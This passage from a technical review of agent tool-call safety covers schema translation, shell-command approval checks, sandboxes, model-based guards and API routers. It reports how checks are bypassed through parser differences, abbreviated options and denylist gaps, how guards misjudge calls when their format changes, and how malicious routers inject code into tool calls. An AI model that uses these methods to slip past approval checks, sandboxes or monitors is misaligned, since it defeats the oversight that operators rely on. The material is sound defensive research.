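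Some schema rewrites change which calls are valid. Agno's *Structured Output Strict Tools* describes a framework that makes every field required before sending a schema to Anthropic, although Anthropic accepts optional fields. The Strands Agents SDK rewrites fields that have no declared type, which can hold any value in JSON Schema. It declares these fields as text unless they use alternatives or similar constructs, so a number that was valid under the original schema becomes invalid.

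A translator can also go out of date. The adapter in RactoGateway, a small gateway, removes numerical limits and text patterns on the grounds that OpenAI ignores or rejects them. OpenAI now lists both as supported, except for fine-tuned models. The permitted schema size has also grown. A user in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema* quoted a limit of 100 properties and five levels of nesting, but the limits are now 5,000 and ten. A translator written for the old rules may therefore discard restrictions that the provider would now enforce.

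Even one provider may treat the same schema in two ways. If a developer doesn't specify whether to use strict mode, OpenAI's current interface tries to rewrite the schema to meet strict mode's requirements, and uses non-strict mode if it can't. The older interface leaves strict mode off. Developers can avoid this difference by setting the mode explicitly. If they request strict mode for an unsuitable schema, OpenAI returns an error. This is inconvenient, but the developer learns that a rule needs a different form, whereas a translator may drop the rule without warning.

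Strict mode doesn't always guarantee exact values either. Anthropic warns that the model may return one of a field's permitted values with different capitalization, without any error, and recommends ignoring case when comparing them. A guard should ignore case only if the executor does too, or if the guard passes the corrected value to the executor.

### Tool names that become the same

A translator may also have to change a tool's name, because naming rules differ. ClawHub's *MCP best practices* gives MCP's recommended limit as 128 characters and includes a dotted name in its examples. Anthropic's *Define tools* also allows 128 characters but no dots, and an earlier version allowed only 64. Google Cloud's documentation gives a limit of 128 characters on one page and 64 on another. Keeping names within the lower limit is safer.

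Replacing characters can give two tools the same name. If a translator turns dots into underscores, `reservations.cancel` and `reservations_cancel` both become `reservations_cancel`. Cutting names at 64 characters also makes any two names identical if they differ only after the 64th character. No fixed rule can avoid every collision, because there are far more possible names of up to 128 characters than of up to 64.

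MCP suggests adding a server prefix to tell apart tools with the same name. The prefix makes names longer, so a translator has to truncate more of them, and it can also cause a collision by itself. If a client joins the server's name and the tool's name with a hyphen, the tool `search` on the server `travel-eu` and the tool `eu-search` on the server `travel` both become `travel-eu-search`. Narrative's *invalid caller tool name* documents a platform that uses hyphens this way for MCP tools. The platform rejects hyphens in the names of tools that callers define, because it couldn't otherwise route the calls safely.

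A translator can avoid the problem by keeping a table of original and shortened names and exiting at startup if two tools get the same short name. It could instead add a number to the later tool's name. But if the number depends on the order in which the tools arrive, a guard and an executor that build their tables separately may number the same tool differently. They should share one table, and the guard should apply its policy to the server's identity and the tool's original name.

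### One name with two contracts

Components can hold different schemas even when nobody translates them. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), an MCP server's tool list may depend on the caller's permissions, and clients may cache it. A guard that fetches the list with its own credentials, or keeps an old copy, may therefore have a different list than the agent has.

Developers may also deliberately run two schemas while upgrading a tool. Caldeira built a demonstration with two versions of the bank's transfer tool that shared a name and wrote to the same ledger. Both required an approval code for transfers above $10,000. This requirement appeared only in a description in the old schema, but the new schema enforced it with a condition.

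The demonstration sent each version a $12,500 transfer without the code. The old schema accepted the call, but the ledger then refused it with the message "transfer rejected", which didn't identify what to correct. With the new schema, the server named the missing field before the call reached the ledger. The agent copied the code from the user's prompt, and the second attempt succeeded.

This illustrates the design but doesn't measure how often it helps, because Caldeira withheld the code from the first call. Caldeira notes that even a capable local model will often include it straight away. The schema also checks only that the code is present and has the expected value, so a real bank's server would have to verify that somebody had approved the transfer.

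Caldeira recommends running the old and new contracts side by side on separate routes before retiring the old one. While both run, the tool's name doesn't identify its schema, so a guard that looks schemas up by name may check a call against the wrong one. The guard also needs the route or the schema version. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz showed that when a guard and a server hold different schemas under one tool name, a field can pass the guard without being checked.

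### The case for closed schemas

Closing the guard's schema prevents this, because the guard then rejects any field that its own schema doesn't declare, whatever the field is for. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz closed it, the guard denied all 207 recorded calls that contained an additional field.

Closed schemas also catch ordinary mistakes. Suppose a customer asks for no email, and the model writes `notify_customer` instead of `notify`. An open schema accepts the call, the server ignores the unknown field, and the customer receives the email anyway. A closed schema rejects the call with an error that names the wrong field, and the model can usually correct the name.

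The drawback appears when a tool changes. If the travel company adds an optional field for the language of the confirmation, an agent with the new schema will start using it. A guard with the old closed schema will deny those calls until somebody approves the update, even though the tool still works. With hundreds of tools from outside developers, such interruptions could become frequent, and an operator might start approving every new schema automatically, which would remove most of the protection.

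Some tools also need fields that nobody can list in advance, such as labels that users invent. The schema can allow any field in the one object that holds these labels, or it can represent them as a list of name-value pairs, as an example in OpenAI's documentation does for a web page's attributes. The pairs have a fixed structure, but the guard still has to check their names and values.

The guard could remove the undeclared fields instead of denying the call, but this is safe only if the executor receives the trimmed call. Removing them also hides mistakes such as `notify_customer`.

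The interruptions seem worth accepting for tools that can spend money, delete data or send information out, because a new field may change what the tool does. An open schema can be risky even for a tool that only retrieves public information, such as a weather forecast, because an additional field can carry private data to the server that runs the tool. An operator who wants fewer interruptions could more safely leave schemas open for tools on the company's own servers than for all read-only tools.

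## Why are shell commands hard to check before they run?

A tool with a tight schema gives the guard a few named values to check. The usual shell tool gives it one string, which is a small program in a language of its own. Suppose the travel company's agent has to save a booking to a file and then cancel it. The canonical record might look like this:

```json
{"tool": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "reservations show $ID > booking.txt && reservations cancel $ID"}}
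```

This tool call is well formed. It names a known tool, its only field appears in the schema and holds text, and any JSON parser will read it the same way. A guard that checks only the format has no information about what the command does.

Bash splits the string into two commands at `&&` and runs the second only if the first succeeds. The `>` sends the first command's output to a file, replacing the file's previous contents. Bash also replaces `$ID` with a value it holds in memory, so the text doesn't show which reservation the agent will cancel. In other commands, it turns wildcards into lists of file names, runs nested commands and inserts their output, and removes quotation marks. Bash takes these steps before it starts a program, and the guard has to predict their result from the text.

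### How coding agents read a command

Most of the evidence comes from agents that write and test software, because they depend heavily on the shell. Their checks usually have three possible results: run the command, ask a person, or refuse. The checks differ mainly in how much of the shell's parsing they reproduce. The simplest search the command for text patterns. Others use a tokenizer, which splits the command into words and operators roughly as the shell would. The most thorough build a syntax tree, which also shows which commands are nested inside others. Some agents have a second language model judge the command, which has its own problems.

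OpenAI's *Rules* describes an agent that uses a syntax tree to split a simple chain into separate commands. The agent compares the beginning of each command with the developer's rules and applies the strictest result to the whole chain. If the script contains variables, wildcards, redirections such as `>` or other advanced features, the agent treats it as one unit without interpreting it. It would also treat the reservation command above as one unit.

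Anthropic's coding agent also splits chained commands, and it removes certain wrappers, such as a program that only sets a time limit, to find the command inside. It runs commands from a built-in read-only list without asking, but asks a person about any command that it can't fully parse or that exceeds 10,000 characters. Anthropic describes patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments as fragile, and warns that a rule against a program covers the way the model usually writes the command but "isn't a security boundary around the program".

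However the agent parses a command, it normally discards the result and gives the shell the original string. All eight coding agents that Li (2026) tested in *ParseGap* did this. The shell then parses the string again, but the harness may have accidentally altered it first.

A survey of 11 open-source agents, Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, gives an idea of how much the reading method matters. In June, the security company published tests with commands whose effect differs from what their text suggests. Some disguised a program's name or nested one command in another, while others used an ordinary program with destructive options. It found ten of the 11 agents exploitable, but for different reasons:

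| How the agent was protected | Agents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns applied to the text | 3 | Missed almost every test command |
| Tokenizer, then patterns | 2 | Missed some nested commands and destructive options |
| A person's approval only | 3 | Users can switch approval off |
| Disposable container | 2 | Users can switch the container off |

So only five of the ten had a text check that failed. The two agents with simple patterns together let through 38 of 39 test commands, while the two with tokenizers let through 6 of 31, although one of these did worse in a looser configuration. The sets of test commands weren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest better parsing helps a lot.

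The 11th agent did better still, as none of 21 test commands passed its check without a question or a refusal. The check also examines nested commands, and it asks a person whenever it finds a variable or a command that feeds its output to a program that could execute it. Harmless commands contain variables too, so developers face many needless questions. The agent's command-line version has an automatic mode that treats most of these questions as approved, and in that mode 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run.

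Many developers also write denylists, which name commands the agent must never run. A denylist can fail even if the check matches it perfectly, because most jobs can be done with many different commands. For *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects. A language model proposed other commands with the same effects as the forbidden ones, and they confirmed those effects by running the commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists missed at least one command they were meant to block. A complete list would need 217 more commands on average.

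Chen and Lin infer a denylist's purpose from the commands it contains. Some developers may only want to prevent the most common accidents, which a short list can do. But a denylist offers little protection against someone trying to get around it, because its rules match how a command is written rather than what it does.

An allowlist, which names the commands an agent may run without asking, fails more safely because the agent must ask before running any other command. But it works only if the check identifies each command correctly and the allowed programs are harmless with any arguments.

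### Three patches for one assumption

Developers have been repairing such checks for more than a year. Li counted 171 public advisories about bypassing the approval of shell commands between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 58 concern ten widely used coding agents, and the other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people also control through messaging services.

OpenClaw's large number of advisories doesn't prove that its command check was worse than the others, because the number also depends on how hard people looked for flaws. OpenClaw collected more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January, and a coordinated audit followed almost at once. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 advisories by mid-April, 77 of them in the component that checks commands.

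OpenClaw's developers patched three flaws in its allowlist between February 22 and 24, and treated them as separate bugs. In the first, the check and the shell interpreted a line break inside quotation marks differently, so the check could miss a nested command. The second involved programs that bundle many small tools. When a user permanently approved one tool, the agent saved the approval for the whole bundle. In the third, the check looked only for the full names of forbidden options, but the program also accepted abbreviations.

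Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the text of a command is enough to identify it. They recommend that the check interpret a command as the shell will, or that the agent bypass the shell and start the program with a list of arguments. The second proposal would remove the confusion over line breaks, but it wouldn't by itself have stopped the abbreviated option, because the program, not the shell, interprets its options.

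*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five advisories for agent software from four days in October. In two of them, the approval check parsed a command differently from the shell. The developers of one affected agent had already discontinued it, so its remaining users will not receive a fix.

### Comparing the check with what happened

Advisories cover only the flaws that researchers happened to find. Li instead gave the same commands to the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents and recorded what each command did when Bash ran it in an isolated container with no network connection.

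Let *s* be the command and σ the state it runs in, including the project's files, the other files on the machine and the environment. *Eff*(*s*, σ) is the set of effects observed when Bash runs *s* without restrictions, where an effect is a program starting or a lasting change to a file. A case is active if this set contains an effect the policy prohibits, and a checker commits a violation if it allows an active case. This is the failure defined earlier, except that Li observed the executor's action instead of deriving it from the text.

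The main policy allowed 18 programs for inspecting files and the system, a few read-only Git commands, and restricted forms of two more programs. It prohibited every lasting file change and every other program. Commands that turned out to do nothing forbidden didn't count, so a checker gained no credit for blocking a broken attack. Six collections contained 4,174 active cases, with some possible overlap:

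| Kind of case | Active cases | Share allowed, strictest to loosest checker |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from earlier advisories | 33 | 6.1% to 63.6% |
| Combinations of shell grammar | 405 | 1.5% to 55.8% |
| Attack templates | 968 | 0.9% to 45.9% |
| Automatically varied commands | 2,685 | 3.6% to 48.7% |
| Arguments of allowed programs | 55 | 16.4% to 85.5% |
| Changes to the project's own files | 28 | 14.3% to 96.4% |

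Every case was designed to break the policy, so these rates don't measure how often checkers fail on everyday commands. The checkers can still be compared, because they were all tested on the same cases.

Li traced the violations to 17 root causes. Seven are parsing differences between the checker and Bash over where a command ends or which words it contains. Five concern the arguments, environment settings or redirections of commands that the checker had identified correctly. Two concern sandboxing or the classification of dangerous commands, and one is that an agent applies its rules in the wrong order. The other two are permissive defaults for unattended runs, which are arguably developers' choices rather than defects. Li reported the new defects privately on November 22 and is withholding the details of unpatched ones for 90 days.

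The violations also occurred when language models operated the complete agents. With two current models, all 16 combinations of agent and model produced a prohibited effect, 14 of them despite rules meant to prevent it. The prompts in these trials mostly requested the commands directly, so the results show that the gaps are real but do not measure how often an attacker could exploit them through a web page or document.

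Stricter checkers also stop more harmless commands. The two checkers that wrongly allowed only two of 316 commands that weren't read-only stopped 17% and 23% of 161 harmless ones. The others stopped fewer harmless commands but wrongly allowed between 12 and 219 of the 316.

### What an allowed program does with its arguments

Five of the eight checkers allowed at most 4% of the grammar cases, so they evidently parse Bash fairly well. But three of those five allowed at least 39 of the 55 cases that relied on the arguments of allowed programs. Across all eight checkers, the number of these cases allowed ranged from 9 to 47.

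Suppose the travel company puts `reservations list` on its allowlist because it displays bookings. The command also has options to save the list to a file or pass it to a second program for formatting. When the agent uses the save option, a good parser splits the command into the same words as Bash and correctly identifies the program, the option and the file name. But Bash's grammar doesn't indicate that this option overwrites a file, because the developers of `reservations` decided what it does. A better shell parser would therefore still allow the command.

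Without rules for the arguments of individual programs, an early version of Li's replacement checker, ShellPlan, still allowed 32 of the 55 cases.

The missing knowledge usually has to come from a person who reads the program's manual. One of the eight agents had special rules for 15 programs and still allowed 20 cases, because rules against known dangers omit whatever their author overlooked. As with closed schemas, it is safer to list the few permitted options for each program and ask about everything else, though somebody has to write each list and keep it current.

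The agent that had passed all of Adversa AI's tests in its default mode allowed nine of the 55 cases in November, the best result of the eight. The two results are consistent because most of Adversa AI's test classes concern how the shell rewrites text, while Li built the 55 cases from the manuals of ordinary programs. Adversa AI had also acknowledged that the agent's check didn't cover every destructive option. Adversa AI was therefore too generous in calling the design "sound", but its advice that other developers adopt the design still makes sense.

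Even complete rules for options wouldn't cover programs built to run other code. A command that runs a project's tests looks the same whatever the tests contain, and the agent may have rewritten them just before. If a stranger contributed the project's build instructions, a routine build can run that stranger's commands. The guard would have to read those files too, and no general procedure can determine everything a program will do from its text.

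One alternative is to check a structured description of the action instead of the shell text. Jing (2026) built such a gate in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*. It checks which file a path actually leads to, but it can't track changes from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the file system.

### What a sandbox adds

A lecture at UT Austin on permission systems separates what an agent can touch from when it must ask. A text check determines when the agent must ask, while a sandbox limits what it can touch. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while the command is running, so there is no need to predict which file a program will open. If the program tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system refuses, however the command was written and whichever option caused the attempt.

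Li ran the 55 argument cases in a read-only sandbox with no text check in front of it, and none made a lasting change to a file. The sandbox did much better than any of the eight text checkers, but its test was narrower. It counted only lasting file changes, so a prohibited program might still have started. The study also excluded attacks that only read private files.

This protection holds only if the sandbox is independent of the text check. In one configuration, the check's approval also switched off the sandbox, so a wrong approval disabled both defences. This left 39 of the 55 cases unprotected, even though the sandbox itself had worked.

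Even a documented sandbox may cover less than a developer expects. Anthropic's sandbox, which wasn't part of Li's tests, limits the files and network addresses that shell commands and any programs they start can reach. It is off by default, doesn't run on native Windows, and doesn't cover the agent's own file tools or local MCP servers. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and if a rule already allows the command, the retry runs without an approval prompt. Developers can turn off these retries and can prevent the agent from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

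Adversa AI is sceptical of relying on containment. It argues that a container works well when its contents are disposable, but a developer's agent often works on the only copy of a project, with real passwords within reach. It adds that developers tend to switch containers off where they are inconvenient. Both objections are fair, but the second applies equally to approval prompts, and configuration can partly address the first. A sandbox on the developer's own machine can give a command access to the project but not to the passwords.

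Harm is more difficult to prevent when it comes from work the agent is supposed to do. Li repeated the test of changes to the project in a sandbox that permits such changes. The sandbox protected all eight of the Git settings and records that the cases targeted, but allowed all 20 changes to ordinary files. This was correct, since a coding agent has to edit files, but a sandbox can't distinguish a useful edit from a harmful one. A harmful edit may also take effect later, if software outside the sandbox reads the file and acts on it. Fadilpašić (2026) reports this weakness in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*.

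The travel company's sandbox would have the same limit. It must let the agent contact the reservation system, and the operating system treats cancelling the right booking and cancelling a stranger's as the same kind of network traffic, so a separate check of the reservation number is still needed. That check is simple if the agent calls `cancel_reservation`, which has a separate field for the number, but much harder if the number is in a shell variable.

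## Do AI guards judge the same action differently when its format changes?

A developer can ask a second language model to judge each call instead of writing rules for every program and option. This guard can usually infer what `reservations cancel` does from the words. It can also compare the call with what the user asked for, which a rule-based command checker can't. But a language model may respond to the wording of a call as well as to its effect, so a normalization layer that rewrites the call could change the verdict even if it preserved the action.

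### How a language model works as a guard

In *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a guard judges each tool call before it runs. The guard receives the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, the proposed call and the descriptions of the available tools. It rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe. The paper's own guard, TS-Guard, writes a short analysis before rating the call. It also decides whether the user's request is harmful and whether the call stems from a prompt injection.

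TS-Guard is a small model trained specifically to act as a guard. A developer can instead give a general-purpose model the same information and a prompt that explains what to block. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works roughly this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that only decides whether to flag a call, and a second stage that reasons about the flagged calls. Anthropic prompts the model to judge a command's real-world impact instead of its surface text. The guard wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic made this guard the default on several subscription plans in August, according to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

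Researchers mostly test AI guards on recorded tool calls in JSON, partly because a program can edit JSON precisely. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took records of successfully completed tasks and used a program to insert one fault into each, for instance by adding a secret key to a call that didn't need it. Because the program changed a known field, the researchers knew which step was unsafe without labelling it by hand. But coding agents write most of their actions as shell commands or program code, so a guard's score on JSON calls may be a poor guide to how it handles those actions.

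### One action in several forms

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested this on steps from TS-Bench, the benchmark in *ToolSafe*. They changed only the proposed call and kept the user's request, the history and the safety label. The cancellation from the earlier examples would take these forms:

| Form | What the guard receives |
|---|---|
| Original | The agent's reason, then `cancel_reservation` with `{"reservation_id": "00417", "notify": true}` |
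| Python | The reason, then a code tool with `cancel_reservation(reservation_id='00417', notify=True)` |
| Shell | The reason, then a shell tool with `cancel_reservation --reservation_id 00417 --notify true` |
| Prose | The reason, then "I will now cancel reservation 00417 with notify set to true." |
| No reason | The original call alone |

A program wrote the Python and shell versions, parsed each one back, and compared the result with the original tool name and arguments. Of 7,182 steps, 6,764 had arguments that the program could parse, and all of those matched the original, so the original labels still applied. A language model wrote the prose versions and other models checked them, so the evidence that they preserve the action is somewhat weaker.

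The main comparison used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection during harmless tasks, and 718 from AgentHarm, which consists mostly of harmful user requests. The eleven guards were five specialized ones, five general-purpose models, and a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that didn't receive the user's request.

Some hosted models give different answers to the same input, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the format caused it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore added two placebos, changes that shouldn't matter. One added a space after the call, and the other added an unused code tool to the list of tools. If *F* is the share of steps on which a guard's verdict differs from its original one, the effect of a form is

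*F*(form) − *F*(placebo).

TS-Guard changed its verdict on 19.4% of AgentDojo steps under the shell form and about 3.8% under the matching placebo, a net effect of 15.6 percentage points.

### Which guards changed their verdicts

The next table gives the share of harmless AgentDojo steps that each guard wrongly blocked in the original form, and the change in percentage points under the other two:

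| Guard | Original | Python | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron (specialized) | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG (specialized) | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent (specialized) | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard (specialized) | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard (specialized) | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
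| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had nearly stable error rates across the code and shell forms. The largest change was 3.4 percentage points, when Gemini wrongly blocked about seven more of the 206 harmless AgentHarm steps. Error rates changed far more for four of the five specialized guards. Prose had little effect on the guards that could accept it, but four specialized guards couldn't process prose because they accept only a parsed tool name and arguments.

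TS-Guard's figures show what such a shift involves. It blocked 7.8% of the 868 harmless AgentDojo steps in the original form and 29% in the shell form. It newly blocked 196 steps and newly allowed about 12. It also caught about 95% of the 352 unsafe steps, up from 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe steps that a guard blocks and the share of harmless steps that it allows. It fell from 0.903 to 0.829:

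(0.88 + 0.92) / 2 ≈ 0.90, but (0.95 + 0.71) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

The figures don't quite establish Demirkiran and Ernstberger's conclusion that TS-Guard became worse at telling unsafe steps from harmless ones, rather than just more cautious. A guard that simply flagged every step more readily would also catch more unsafe steps and block more harmless ones, and beyond some point its balanced accuracy would fall too. The difference matters because an operator may be able to correct excess caution by changing a threshold, whereas a reduced ability to tell the steps apart requires a better guard or better input.

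The shell form raised TS-Guard's false alarms by 37.8 points on a third collection, which resembles its training data, so training on similar tasks didn't prevent errors when the format was unfamiliar.

The results for AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, three of the specialized guards, need more caution because these guards normally judge whole plans or completed records, and the researchers had to adapt them to single steps. AgentDoG blocked 63% of harmless steps before anyone rewrote them. The changes in the three guards' judgments show that they are unstable in this role, but not how well they do their intended job. Of the two guards designed for single steps, one changed its judgments greatly and the other hardly at all.

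StepGuard, the stable guard, was also trained on JSON calls. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained it on groups of records that share a history but continue with either an unsafe action or a safe one. They added harmless tasks that use the same tools, so it wouldn't treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. This could explain why it didn't flag actions just for using a generic shell tool. But StepGuard differs from the other guards in several ways, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say five guards are too few to identify the property responsible.

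### The cost of blocked work

In most of the additional errors, the guards blocked harmless actions. The specialized guards caught about as many unsafe actions in shell form as before, or more, so an attacker would gain little against them just by having the agent write a call as a shell command.

Wrong refusals can still make an agent unusable. Anthropic's agent normally tries another approach after a refusal, but it stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Under the same limit, a guard that wrongly blocks 7.8% of harmless calls would reach 20 refusals after about 256 such calls, and one that blocks 29% would reach it after about 69. An operator who is interrupted this often may loosen the guard or switch it off, which would turn the false alarms into a safety problem.

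Nemotron, a small open-weight model, became more permissive on AgentHarm under the shell form. The share of harmless steps it wrongly blocked fell by 5.8 percentage points, and it caught about as many unsafe ones. That was an improvement in this test, but it also means operators can't assume that changing the format will always make a guard stricter.

### Structured data as a skill of its own

*TraceSafe* may explain why the stronger general-purpose models were stable. Chen and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialized guards on more than 1,000 records with 12 kinds of fault. Scores correlated strongly with results on a test of finding errors in text based on structured data (0.80) and fairly well with results on a programming test (0.63). They barely correlated (0.05) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules.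 Chen and colleagues infer that a guard must parse a complicated call correctly before it can recognize the danger in it.

The inference is plausible, but it partly reflects how the benchmark was designed. Seven of the 12 faults are mistakes such as an invented tool name or a missing type, which a guard can find only by comparing the call with the tool definitions. The study also didn't present the same call in different formats, so unlike Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, it can't separate the effect of format from that of content.

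In *TraceSafe*, many general-purpose models flagged nearly everything, while most of the specialized guards, built mainly for chat, flagged very little. When Qwen3-14B had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", its average accuracy across harmless and faulty records was 48.4%, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 83.6% when it could choose "benign" or one of four kinds of fault. Several other models didn't improve with the extra options.

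A classifier trained on one kind of text can misclassify another kind with high confidence. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system that includes a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections. In its strictest configuration, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these errors by labeling ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as injections. The default configuration bypasses the classifier for the kinds of action it tends to misclassify, and it blocked none of the 50.

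Training a guard on several formats can reduce the problem. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. During training, they rewarded a small guard for representing different versions of the same case similarly. On three benchmarks with formats or policies that the guard hadn't seen, its average F1 score rose by 45 points. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the reward for similar representations, the score was 20.5 points lower.

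Pham and colleagues didn't test Python and shell versions of the same call, but a developer could use a converter like Demirkiran and Ernstberger's to generate such versions automatically as training examples.

### Turning the call back into JSON

An operator can also change the guard's input instead of the guard itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a 40-line parser that converts their Python and shell versions of each call back to the original tool name and JSON arguments, which removes the effect of the format. A normalization layer can therefore help a guard by presenting every call in the format the guard handles best.

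This result follows from the design of the test, in which every rewritten call was reversible. The researchers used one fixed style for each form, with a single call and every value written out, and they didn't execute any commands. Real agents chain commands, write loops and use variables. For example, the earlier command that saves and then cancels reservation `$ID` contains two actions and a number that isn't in the text. If a parser guesses what such a command does, the guard will judge an action that may never happen. It would be safer to also give the guard the original text and mark whatever the parser couldn't translate. Even a correct translation protects only the guard's judgment, unless the executor uses the same parse.

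Operators can also measure how format affects their own guard's judgments before they choose a format. The main tests of all the guards cost about $230 in computing, so testing one guard on an operator's own calls should be affordable.

### What a guard learns from the agent's reason

Besides rewriting a call, many canonical records omit the agent's reason for it, which can also influence a guard. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the reason from the AgentDojo steps, the share of harmless steps wrongly blocked rose by 11.9 percentage points for AgentDoG, 5.0 for Nemotron and 3.6 for Llama, but fell by 3.2 for Claude. In these steps, the agent's reason often repeats the planted instruction, which apparently made Claude suspicious of harmless calls.

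When Gemini wasn't given the user's request, it caught 76% of unsafe steps on AgentHarm, compared with 83% when it was. Removing the agent's reason as well lowered the rate by another 4.4 points, but removing only the reason did not lower it. Gemini evidently used the reason as a substitute for the missing request. Nobody has run this control on the specialized guards, so the changes in their results may have another cause.

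Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its guard so that the agent can't persuade the guard to approve a bad action. It also hides the results of earlier calls, which may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic showed the guard both, the guard did worse on the test of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When it hid the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the guard missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

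These findings are fairly consistent. The user's request is the most useful context, but a record with only a tool name and arguments omits it. The framework can copy the request directly from the conversation instead of relying on the agent's summary. The agent's stated reason for the action is a weaker substitute because an attacker may influence it.

Context is harder to manipulate when the software observes it directly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's guard with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the guard more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the guard then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%.

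*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approval system that gives the guard a short report of what a command did in a sandbox. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record of the command's activity. In one case, a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code. Anthropic's guard allowed the command, but the approving model blocked it because the report showed the overwritten file. The report would list the same overwritten file whether the agent had started the tool from Python or from a shell.

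## What can a gateway that translates calls see and change?

A guard can check only the call that reaches it, and in many deployments a gateway has already handled that call. Gateways between the agent and the model's provider, often called API routers or relays, handle a call before the guard does. Gateways between the agent and its tool servers may handle a call after the guard has approved it.

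A router lets developers reach many providers through one address, with one key and one message format, and can switch to another provider if one fails. A company can also keep its providers' keys in one place, limit spending and apply the same rules to all its agents. Some people buy access from resellers because it costs less or a provider doesn't serve their region. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, counted more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router, although automated installations probably account for many of them.

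### Why the agent can't check a translation

Encryption protects a message only between the two ends of a connection. A developer who uses a router enters its address in place of the provider's, so the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request, chooses an account with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The response returns the same way. The router therefore has the prompts, the tool definitions, the contents of files and any passwords in them in plain text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the intended behaviour of a router.

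A router that translates also has to parse each response and write a new one in the agent's format.

An honest router sends the agent a faithful translation of the provider's response. But the agent sees only what the router sends, and almost any well-formed response could be a faithful translation of something a model wrote. The agent therefore can't tell from the response alone whether the router altered the call. Checking the router's certificate more strictly doesn't help, because the certificate proves only that the agent has reached the right router.

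### A test of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on the full paper, describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account on each router and had a coding agent work through it on realistic tasks such as installing packages and editing files. They executed every returned tool call in a sandbox and recorded its network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent reviewed whatever looked suspicious. A router counted as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled. The researchers also planted credentials in the traffic and watched for anyone using them.

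| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected code, counting the two that did so only under certain conditions. The true share may be higher, because one of those two injected nothing during its first 50 requests, and other routers may inject code only under conditions that the tests never met. But the sample covers only the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and none was an enterprise service.

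Liu and colleagues then built their own malicious router and connected four agent frameworks to it, including Claude Code and Codex. None of the four checked whether a response matched what the provider had sent, and at least 99.6% of the altered calls arrived in a form the framework could use. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped these calls.

An honest router may also forward requests to a dishonest one. A reseller can buy access from an aggregator, which uses a third router to reach the provider, and the developer chooses only the reseller. To study such chains, the researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys. Other people's routers began sending traffic through them, including 440 coding sessions that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, the agent executed tool calls without asking anyone.

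A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because if 2% of all routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would include no such router about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also chose English-language services that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and their short, harmless requests could have missed attacks that depend on longer sessions.

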